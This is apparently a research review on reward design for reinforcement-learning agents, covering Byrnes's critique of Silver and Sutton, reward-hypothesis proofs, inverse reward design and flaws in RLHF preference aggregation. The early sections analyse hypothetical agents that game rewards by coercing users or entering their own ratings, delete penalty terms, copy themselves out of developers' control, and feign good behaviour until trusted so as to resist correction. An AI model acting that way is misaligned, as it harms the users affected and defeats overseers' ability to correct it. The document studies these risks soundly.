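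A designer could instead count no more than 10,000 steps a day. The moderate plan would then score 14.1 and the paint shaker 13.0, although an agent following the moderate plan could still gain 0.1 by shaking the tracker for the last thousand steps. Caps like this can greatly reduce the reward for cheating, but only for kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of.

Silver and Sutton would expect the user to complain about the missing tracker, and the network to change the reward. Byrnes replies that adjusting the reward helps only if the network can produce a safe one. He imagines a network that sets a hundred coefficients, one each for body mass index, company profits, Facebook likes and so on. If these form what he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", where every combination leads a powerful agent to behave badly, no method of choosing among them will help.

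His examples show how particular signals can fail, but they don't show that every combination is bad. A mixture may be harder to cheat than any one of its parts, since an agent that drugged the user might lose reward based on heart rate. But Silver and Sutton's proposal needs a safe combination, and they have not shown that one exists.

An agent whose objective is user satisfaction can also game its reward. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that one could treat grounded human feedback as the single overall reward, and the other signals as means of earning it. Byrnes answers that the agent could then gain reward by forcing people to give better feedback, or by altering them so that they do. For example, an agent that can write data to the user's phone could enter a rating of 10 out of 10 itself.

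### When the learned values differ from the reward

Many agents learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. They use it to compare plans they haven't carried out yet, so even a well-chosen reward function influences their choice only indirectly. Training moves the predictions towards the rewards the agent actually receives, but they may be wrong about a plan unlike anything it has tried.

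Byrnes illustrates the difference with addictive drugs. Taking one would be highly rewarding, but many people avoid it because they expect to dislike the consequences. Some people also change their own rewards, as when a person with alcoholism takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but a designer would not want an agent to edit its reward function to suit its current values.

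The agent usually corrects the mistake after carrying out the plan, when it receives less reward than it predicted and updates its value function. That correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself onto computers outside its developers' control, or to rewrite its reward function. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) adds that a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no influence on how the agent currently evaluates plans. For example, a fitness agent's reward function might include a large penalty for distressing its user. If the agent had never distressed a user, it would have learned nothing from the penalty and might delete it.

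### Correcting an agent that expects correction

Designers already correct bad rewards by training an agent, looking at what it does and changing the reward, as GT Sophy's team did. In CoastRunners, for example, they could reward the boat for passing points along the course or remove the targets. Byrnes calls this method "a great approach for today" and expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for some time.

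He argues that it stops working when an agent plans well enough to take its designers into account. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its designers to interrupt its plan will look for a plan that survives the interruption, perhaps by behaving well until they trust it. The designers may then have a better reward function but no way to install it, which is one sense in which a reward could be unchangeable.

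Byrnes was reasoning about agents that did not yet exist, and he reports no experiment. The argument holds only if the agent has goals that extend far into the future, understands that people may change it, and can do something about that. Silver and Sutton hope for agents that meet the first condition, pursuing an aim over months or years. The other two depend on how capable the agent is and how much access it has.

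One remedy is to reward the agent only for short-term results, such as better fitness within the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might reduce the danger, but it would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive. He also points to DeepMind researchers working on a technique called MONA, who want to prevent effective strategies that people do not understand, while Silver and Sutton regard such strategies as the main benefit of grounded rewards. A human rater who rejects every plan they don't understand will reject some good plans, but also some dangerous ones.

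### Replies to the criticism

At the end of their paper, Silver and Sutton accept that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They answer that an agent which keeps learning could notice that it is causing concern and change its behaviour, and that its reward function could change too. For example, if an agent were rewarded for making paperclips, people could object, and the reward could be modified long before the agent used up the Earth's resources.

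They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them, with "no guarantee of perfect alignment" in either case. The comparison works for an employee who exploits a bonus scheme, because the employer can usually rewrite the scheme the next year. It would be less reassuring if the employee also controlled the payments and could hide complaints.

Silver made a similar case on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He imagined a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being that understands people's signals of distress and happiness. If it made too many paperclips and upset people, it would choose a different combination of signals. Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the agent could also reduce signs of distress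 by changing or coercing the people who show them.

Sutton has been more dismissive of the worry, asking in a talk that Byrnes also quotes whether AIs are really threatening us when "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Sutton's paper predicts at length what future agents will be able to do, and argues that it is therefore fair to predict their motives too.

Gradual correction therefore seems workable as long as mistakes are visible and reversible and the agent cannot interfere with the people or instruments that report them. Silver and Sutton do not explain how to maintain these conditions as agents become more capable.

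### Whether capable agents need the problem solved first

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve much of reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents at all. The commenter imagines a million AI researchers whose reward favours papers that look good. They would produce convincing papers whose ideas did not work, and progress would stall until somebody fixed the reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, avoided this problem because a board game leaves an agent very little room to cheat.

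Byrnes doubts that cheating would hold developers back for long. They could give customers a reward button and tell them to press it only once they were sure the product worked. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The delay would make rewards rare, but he expects agents to learn to cope with that on the way to human-level AI. An agent could earn a lot of money under this arrangement until it could seize the button.

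The button supplies what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, because the customer presses it after seeing the result. It would work for umbrellas, but Byrnes thinks it would fail for research into AI safety. People can believe a wrong argument about safety for years, so the agent would learn to produce arguments that persuade them.

The commenter objects that waiting for people to grade results would lose most of the benefit of automation. The underlying disagreement is about how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. The commenter thinks checking is much easier in many fields, which would make both useful and safe behaviour easier to reward. If Byrnes is right, market pressure will remove only the forms of cheating that customers notice.

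### The argument in 2026

Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. He considers the reply that early agents will be too clumsy to hide bad behaviour, so people will notice it and fix it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people would notice it. But designers have mostly fixed misbehaving agents by blocking each exploit as it appeared, and he does not expect this to work for an agent that makes creative plans in the real world.

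Byrnes also criticises the use of a trained network as the reward, which the two-level scheme proposes. When researchers search for the image that a classifier scores most highly, they often find a strange pattern unlike any real photograph. He expects a strong agent to find similarly strange ways to score highly on a learned reward. Developers could penalise behaviour that differs too much from the training examples, but he thinks the penalty would also suppress the new ideas they want.

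Byrnes's warning covers agents that choose their actions mainly through reinforcement learning or planning. He excludes today's large language models because he thinks they still get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. He also believes that a safe reward function probably exists, and looks for clues in the human brain. His *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025) calls one part of the brain's reward system "Approval Reward", and he thinks this part has a large role in human morality. Unlike a step counter or an exam result, which records only what happened, these rewards depend, in his account, partly on what a person is thinking.

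Silver and Sutton have each started a company. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. One of its backers, the British government's Sovereign AI (2026), says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Sequoia, another investor, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training or imitation and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". The forecasting group FutureSearch notes that the company advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer" in September and has published no paper, demonstration or benchmark.

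If Silver's agents do learn in specially built worlds, people will again decide what those worlds contain and what earns reward there. Sutton is more sceptical of simulation. In Sequoia's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he says that the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". He founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In the same interview, Javed sees some value in simulators but wants agents to build their own from experience, so that they can correct them without waiting for an engineer. The interview is about how agents can keep learning, and neither man addresses the danger that agents will game their rewards.

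### Who chooses the measurements

Silver and Sutton's proposal reduces the number of human judgements but does not eliminate them. In the fitness example, the user chose the goal, and a designer chose heart rate, sleep and steps to represent it. Blood pressure and sore knees therefore did not affect the reward. The user's satisfaction then determined how much weight sleep received relative to steps.

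Mathewson would ask people to watch the agent and judge its behaviour. Silver and Sutton would ask them which results matter, measure those results, and later ask whether they were happy with them. This method needs fewer opinions and can detect harm that someone watching would miss, but only if somebody records that harm. A kitchen robot could learn from cases of food poisoning to keep raw chicken away from the salad. But if nobody told it about the illness, it would get the same reward wherever it put the chicken.

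## What can be proved about a reward fixed in advance

Mathewson would base an agent's reward on people's opinions, while Silver and Sutton would base it on measured results. Both proposals assume that a number received at each step can express what somebody wants. Sutton called this assumption the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of these numbers over time. Researchers have since proved when the hypothesis is true. They have also studied how an agent could handle a reward that its designer got wrong or has not chosen yet.

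### When a goal can be written as a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything that the agent observes and does. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 90 per cent chance of a tidy kitchen and a 10 per cent chance of a broken plate. They prove that a reward function can express the preferences if and only if these conditions hold:

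- Completeness. Of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence. Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
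- Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a number u can measure how good each history is. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it changes u, but working that out might require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone:

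u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a single step and h is whatever follows it. This is the return introduced at the start of the report, except that γ can vary from step to step. The theorem comes with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Some sensible goals break these conditions. Suppose a kitchen robot should wash as many dishes as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Plan A washes 10 and breaks none. Plan B washes 20 and breaks 2, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works. Plan B then washes 10 and breaks 1 on average, which is within the limit, while plan A washes only 5. B is now better, even though the coin toss affects both plans equally, so the goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with this kind of limit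 can also violate continuity.

A designer could replace the limit with a penalty, for example by subtracting 6 for each broken dish. Plan A would then score 10 and plan B 8, and the coin toss would halve both scores without changing their order. But this changes the goal, because enough extra washing would now justify any number of broken dishes.

The theorem comes with an algorithm that builds a reward from the designer's preferences. The designer compares every possible step, and every step repeated twice, with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. If one washed plate is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, then γ for that step is 0.9. This is quick when an agent can observe only a few things. But even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, and the designer would have to compare them all. A reward for a tidy kitchen may therefore exist even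 if nobody has a practical way to write it.

### A goal that no simple reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such a reward cannot express some goals.

The table has a left place and a right place. The robot alternates between them, meal after meal, and puts a blue or white plate at each. Its choice of plate does not affect where it goes next. Its owner wants the plates to match and does not care about the colour. The robot's state is only the place where it is standing.

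Let L be the discounted number of visits to the left place, and let N be the same for the right place. The robot's choices do not affect its route, so L and N are the same for every policy. If R(left, blue) is the reward for putting a blue plate on the left, and so on, the four possible policies earn these returns:

| Left plate | Right plate | Return | With 1 per blue plate, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
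| Blue | Blue | L·R(left, blue) + N·R(right, blue) | 100 |
| White | White | L·R(left, white) + N·R(right, white) | 0 |
| Blue | White | L·R(left, blue) + N·R(right, white) | 50.25 |
| White | Blue | L·R(left, white) + N·R(right, blue) | 49.75 |

The returns of the two matching policies add up to

L·[R(left, blue) + R(left, white)] + N·[R(right, blue) + R(right, white)]

and the returns of the two mismatched policies contain exactly the same four terms. If both matching policies earned more than both mismatched ones, the first total would have to be larger than the second. The totals are always equal, so no such reward exists.

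Abel and colleagues use the opposite goal, a different action in each state, but swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns one problem into the other. They add in their appendix that changing the discount factor or how the states follow one another does not help. Any reward that makes both good policies optimal makes the other two optimal too.

In practice, the owner could easily get around this problem. Rewarding blue plates would produce a matching table, although the robot would never use the white ones. If the robot's state also included the last plate it put down, the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the next plate matched. Both matching policies would then receive a total reward of 99, and both mismatched policies would receive 0.

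This is also why the goal breaks temporal γ-indifference, one of the five conditions. Under that condition, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse which is better. Here, a blue plate is better than a white one after a blue plate, but worse after a white plate.

Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* proves that a reward made of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

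The paper, from 2023, gives the exact conditions under which a single number is enough. The table example could instead use two numbers, one that subtracts 1 for each blue plate on the left and each white plate on the right, and another that does the reverse. With γ = 0.99, both matching policies keep both totals above −51, while each mismatched policy brings one of them down to −100. The agent then has to meet two limits instead of maximising one sum. Bowling and colleagues point out that anything this can express beyond what a single sum can always violates at least one of their conditions.

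Even randomly chosen goals can lack a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment.

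They also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who does not know which environment an agent will act in may therefore be unable to write one correct reward in advance.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who tests a robot in one kitchen can overlook something that turns up in another, such as a cat asleep on the worktop. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it. The designer presumably kept the reward because it produced good behaviour in the training environment, so it is strong evidence of what the designer wanted in situations that occurred there, but very weak evidence for any others.

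Let v be the weights that the designer wrote, w the weights that the designer might have intended, and M the training environment. The probability that the designer would write v is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a path that the agent takes through M when it follows v, and φ(ξ) counts what is on the path, such as squares of grass. The path's true value to the designer is w · φ(ξ), the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its intended weight. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If β is 1 and one reward leads to behaviour worth 2 more than another, the designer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the better reward.

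Bayes' rule then gives the agent's belief about the intended weights:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w)

where P(w) is what the agent believed before it saw the written reward. Other methods make a similar inference from people's judgements of behaviour.

The paper's main example is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass along the way. Its designer tests it on a map without lava and never thinks about lava. The robot crosses no lava on that map whatever reward she writes, so the intended weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The agent therefore learns nothing about that weight from her reward.

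As an illustration, suppose that each step reduces the reward by 1 and that the agent assigns equal probability to three possible weights for a square of lava. It can take a four-step path across two squares of lava or an eight-step detour.

| Intended weight on lava | Path through lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

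Uncertainty about the reward protects the agent only if it is also cautious, because an agent that maximized its average reward across the possible reward functions would drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps contained 5 per cent lava. Agents that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings for lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The cautious agent using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

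In a harder version, the agent couldn't see the terrain type and instead received 50 measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used these measurements directly. Every agent did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Agents that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to use the labels instead of the measurements, which made it harder to judge how uncertain to be about the reward. Similarly, a household robot whose vision system had no category for cats might treat a sleeping cat as a cushion.

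Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, it must solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and its model of designers' mistakes is simple. They did not test it with human designers. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss opportunities, such as a pot of gold, so they suggest that the robot ask the designer further questions.

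### Letting the robot choose the test cases

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a way to ask such questions before the robot goes into service. The robot looks for revealing situations itself instead of waiting for the designer to come across a failure. It proposes a new test environment, the designer writes a reward that works there, and the robot updates its belief about the intended reward with a formula like the one above.

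The robot chooses the environment where it expects the designer's answer to reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose it considers four rewards equally likely. If all four would produce the same behaviour on an empty road, testing that road teaches it nothing. If two would make the car overtake on a busier road and the other two would make it wait, the designer's answer could rule out half the candidates.

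The experiments used a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method found good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most traffic close by. Some of the most useful test environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash.

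They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. Rewards designed with the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven coded rules, including rules against collisions, leaving the road and unnecessary stops. As Mathewson would expect, the experts who watched the agent also objected to some behaviour that broke none of the rules, such as narrowly missing another car. However, they watched it in a simulator, where a crash harmed nobody.

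The method needs a simulator, or a learned model of the world, and a realistic collection of environments to choose from. It could propose a test with a cat on the worktop, for example, only if somebody had put cats in the simulator. He and Dragan warn that if the real world differs drastically from the collection of environments, the robot may still fail in unexpected ways.

### When the designer misunderstands the world

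Both methods assume that the designer can write a reward that works at least in the test environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) considers a designer who is mistaken about what the robot's actions do.

In one example, a robot can press one of two switches. The left switch leads to a safe state and the right switch to an unsafe one, but the designer believes the opposite. She wants the robot to reach the safe state, so she will accept only a reward that is higher for pressing the right switch. Given that reward, the robot presses the right switch and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that was higher for the left switch would work, but she would reject it as a mistake. No reward both satisfies her and produces the result she expects, so even an agent that correctly inferred the reward she had in mind would end up in the unsafe state.

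The example depends on the designer being able to reward only the pressing of a switch. This is because the reward depends on a state and the action taken there, and the robot takes no action in the two final states. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the robot could find the correct switch for itself. This favours rewarding results over actions, as Silver and Sutton recommend, provided that a sensor can recognise the safe state. Rewarding results would not help with results that the designer wrongly thinks are impossible. For example, someone who does not know that a robot can jump onto the table has no reason to include a penalty for it.

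Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the robot look for the expectations behind a reward. They define an expectation as a condition on how often the robot visits certain states, such as reaching the sink at least sometimes or never entering the nursery. The robot works out what the best policies would do if the designer's beliefs were true. Any state that all of those policies visit might be a goal, and one that none of them visits might be forbidden. The robot then looks for a policy that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state in the real environment. If it cannot find one, it asks the designer about the states that cause the conflict.

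They tested this in five kinds of grid world, with between 9 and 144 squares, where the simulated designer was wrong about details such as obstacles or doors. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes even on the largest. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence against the original method because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out its calculation of how likely each reward was. Their own method violates no expectations as long as the designer answers correctly, but the robot has to know the designer's mistaken beliefs from the start, and in a real kitchen it would first have to discover them.

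### Exploring before there is a reward

A designer who is unsure about the reward could let the agent explore first and choose the reward later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts without a reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, the designer supplies a reward function, and the agent has to find a good policy from its records without acting again.

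For each state and each moment in an episode, the agent learns a policy solely for reaching that state at that moment. It then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it, and records the results, which it uses to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Once the agent is given a reward, it can plan with these estimates.

Suppose there are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent can find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The same records work for any number of reward functions, even if the designer chooses each one after seeing the results of the last. When ε is small, the number of episodes required grows in proportion to

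H⁵S²A / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that every method with this guarantee needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes, whereas an agent that knows its reward from the start needs about SAH²/ε². Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the cost by roughly the number of states.

With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.25, the last two formulas give about 256 million and 2.6 million episodes, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. A robot that took one step per second would need about 160 years without a reward and 1.6 years with one. A kitchen has far more states. Ten objects that can each be in any of ten places have 10¹⁰ possible arrangements, and the formula for learning without a reward squares the number of states.

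Later work reduced the number of episodes needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) does this with a simpler algorithm, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes further improvements in how the number grows with episode length. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces the table of states with a linear model based on d features. For a linear version, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* reports a bound that grows as d³H⁶/ε², which no longer depends on the number of states. Even so, with ten features and the same H and ε, the bound is about a trillion episodes before constant factors, and somebody has to find features that make the linear model accurate.

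The guarantee also assumes that the environment resets after each episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps, but a kitchen cannot be reset after a fire. The agent also cannot avoid fires while it explores, because a later reward might depend on what happens in them. In the example with 100 states, the algorithm may ignore a state only if no policy reaches it with a probability above about three in a million. An agent that explores without a reward cannot know which states are disasters, so this kind of exploration suits simulators and other places where mistakes do little harm.

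If those conditions hold, the designer can revise the reward every evening without sending the robot out to collect more data. But the new reward can use only what the robot recorded. If the records show where each pan was but not whether it was clean, the designer can't use them to train the robot to put away only clean pans.

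## Why human opinions do not convert cleanly into a reward

Mathewson would train reward models on people's judgements of what an agent does, but he calls this "a hard modelling problem" because people often hold conflicting views and may contradict today what they said yesterday. The usual way of turning judgements into numbers treats all of this as random noise.

### From comparisons to scores

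In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours, and training fits a reward model to their choices. Most designers link choices to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two behaviours, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

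This is the logistic function of the score difference, d. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and the chance approaches 100 per cent as d grows. Suppose people prefer A in 75 per cent of comparisons. Then e^(−d) must equal 1/3, so d = ln 3, or about 1.1. If they prefer A in 90 per cent of comparisons, d = ln 9, or about 2.2.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the model's predictions. The differences also add up, so if people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C 75 per cent of the time, A's score is 2.2 above C's. The model then predicts that people will prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. In practice, a neural network produces the scores, and it can also score behaviours that nobody has judged.

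*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) recounts an earlier proof that if people see everything that happens and choose according to this formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. But experiments with human trainers have shown that real people depart from the formula.

Even when the formula fits, a score difference measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which may have little to do with how much better that option is. If 99 per cent of people slightly prefer folded tea towels to crumpled ones, the difference is 4.6. If some raters overlook the hob, and 75 per cent of choices favour the attempt that did not leave the gas on, the difference is only 1.1.

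### Preferences that go in circles

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a kitchen and disagree about where the robot should put the crockery.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cupboards | Shelves | Worktop |
| Ben | Shelves | Worktop | Cupboards |
| Chloe | Worktop | Cupboards | Shelves |

Each of the three people has consistent preferences, but two of them prefer cupboards to shelves, two prefer shelves to the worktop, and two prefer the worktop to cupboards. A two-thirds majority requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so adding the three differences would put the score for cupboards 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The closest fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, and collecting more comparisons would not improve it.

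A model can represent circular preferences if it gives each option several numbers instead of one score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested such a model, which predicted people's choices better than Bradley–Terry models did, both on data with circular preferences and on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But accurate predictions don't determine where the robot should put the plates, since two of the three housemates will always prefer somewhere else. The robot could choose a place at random each day. No fixed place would beat this lottery in a majority vote, but all three housemates might still prefer a fixed place so that they know where the plates are.

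### Raters who differ in ways the model cannot see

Disagreement between people distorts the scores even when their combined preferences don't form a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to say less about the grant.

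Suppose that 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 point of value from a line about the grant, while the other 20 per cent are poorer students who gain 5. The average effect is −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2, so the line is worth including. But four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the answer without it gets a reward that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. That gap would be the same if each poorer student gained 5,000 points.

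Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each option wins against the others. This ranking can put one option first even when a majority prefers another. For example, three of five housemates might want everything put away, while the other two want the things they use every day left out, even in a messy heap, so they don't have to search the cupboards. All five prefer a neat row to a heap. The neat row then ranks first, winning an average of 70% of its comparisons against 60% for putting everything away, although three of the five would rather put everything away.

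| | Against "put away" | Against "neat row" | Against "heap" | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything away | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Leave a neat row | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Leave a heap | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers putting everything away to either a neat row or a heap, yet the neat row gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with the heap. If the designer had left out the heap, putting everything away would have scored 0.41 higher than the neat row. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on which bad options the designer happened to include.

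The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three housemates who want a clear worktop claimed to prefer the heap to the neat row, the neat row's Borda count would fall to 40 per cent and the heap's would rise to 50, so the clear worktop would win with 60.

The economist Kenneth Arrow required that a choice from a menu not depend on anyone's opinion of options outside it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains that this condition, together with Arrow's others, makes it impossible to combine individual preferences into a single ranking. It also discusses Pearce's argument that the condition leaves out something important, because a choice between two options must depend on more than people's preferences between them. In the grant example, the missing information is how much the poorer students stand to lose.

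Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context only adds independent noise, similarly distributed for every option, the method's scores normally rank the options by their average value. But they prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many people make them.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that can show where people disagree. It gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that people judge the answer differently, or by different standards.

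The researchers tested this on chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data used to train the reward models did not show which criterion the raters had used. The researchers then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

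| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, judging each answer by the bottom of its range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ranges of scores showed that the data mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. Judging answers by the bottom of the range roughly halved the preference for harmful ones. The experiment tested reward models but did not train a chatbot on them.

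Caution helps here because refusing a harmful request is a safe option. The cautious choice is less clear for the grant, because it depends on how leaving the line out is scored. If leaving it out counts as 0 for everyone, including it has a worst case of −1, so a cautious rule omits it. If leaving it out counts as −5 for a poorer student, the rule includes it. Comparisons cannot show which score is right, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores does not change any of that person's choices.

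### Choosing a voting rule openly

Designers could choose a rule for combining opinions instead of accepting the Borda count by default. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that uses voting theory to find faults in current methods and design alternatives. Different rules can produce very different results. Suppose the chatbot could also give a full page on the grant, and that its designer somehow knew what each answer was worth to each group.

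| | Well-off users (80%) | Poorer users (20%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| One line | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 5 |
| A full page | 6 | 12 | 7.2 | 6 |

Under a majority vote, the agent would not mention the grant. Choosing the option with the highest average would give the grant one line, and a rule that protects the worse-off group would give it a full page. If a randomly chosen user decided, the agent would omit the grant four times in five and give it a full page otherwise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such rules express different moral priorities, and that representing people's disagreement accurately does not determine which rule a system should follow.

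One argument for the average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Applied to an AI system, it implies that the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if the system and each person satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, all share the same beliefs, and the system follows any unanimous preference. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and comparisons do not show whether one person's 5 is worth as much as another's.

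### What behaviour reveals about what people want

Suppose a robot watches its owner leave the dishes until morning every night. The owner may care more about sleep than about a clean kitchen, or may want a clean kitchen and keep putting off the work. How the robot should help depends on which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The robot observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The one-line proof is that any R fits this policy when paired with a planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

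An obvious response is to pick the simplest explanation. But some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

| What the owner wants | How the owner pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Always acts this way, whatever the goal |
| Exactly what the owner does at each moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what the owner does at each moment | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

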